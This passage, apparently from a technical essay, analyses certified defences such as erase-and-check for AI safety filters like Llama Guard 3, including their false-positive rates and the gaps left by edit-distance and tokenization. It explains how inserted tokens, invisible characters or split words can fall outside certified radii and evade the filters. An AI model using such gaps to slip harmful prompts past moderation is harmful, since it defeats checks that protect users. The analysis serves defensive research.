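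Erase-and-check would be easy to apply to a modern guard, because its proof works for any filter. Llama Guard 3 blocked about 98 of the 100 plain harmful requests in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, so wrapping it in erase-and-check would certify a detection rate of about 98 per cent on those requests. But Llama Guard 3 also blocked 23 of the 100 harmless requests without erase-and-check, and checking erased versions as well could only increase that number. Operators need to know how large the increase would be, but nobody seems to have published that measurement.

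### Errors, meaning and the unit of counting

A certificate preserves the base classifier's verdict whether or not that verdict is right. If the filter misses a harmful prompt that has no inserted tokens, erase-and-check offers no guarantee for it, and randomised deletion can certify the wrong label with high confidence. Some of these errors may be unavoidable. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are computational barriers to catching all harmful prompts with a filter much weaker than the model it protects.

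Edit distance also ignores meaning. The *RS-Del* paper gives the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier with a certificate of radius 1 for the first sentence must give all three the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. Similarly, a moderation classifier with a certificate for a harmless message would have to label it safe even if a few added words made it harmful. Erase-and-check can make the opposite error and flag a harmless prompt, because erasing one word can turn a question about how to avoid committing fraud into a question about committing it.

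A guarantee against a few inserted tokens may not cover the edits that matter, because an added refusal of nine or ten words is longer than most certified radii for text.

The radius depends on what counts as one token. Huang and colleagues count an attacker's edits in words separated by spaces, so an invisible character inside a word counts as one substitution, and one in every word of a 30-word prompt counts as 30. With BERT's tokens, a single hyphen inside "tokenizer" can replace "token" with "to", "-" and "ken", which is three edits. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) measures the token-level edit distance that retokenization creates, which can be large.

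Kumar and colleagues partly solve this problem by turning each erased version back into text before passing it to the filter, a form of canonical re-encoding. Erasing the hyphen then restores "tokenizer" with its usual tokens. But this works only if the added characters form their own tokens. If an added letter merges with its neighbours into a different token, erasing whole tokens can't recover the original word, and the proof no longer applies. Applying erase-and-check to characters instead of tokens would close that gap, but it would need many more versions for the same number of edits, because a prompt has several times as many characters as tokens.
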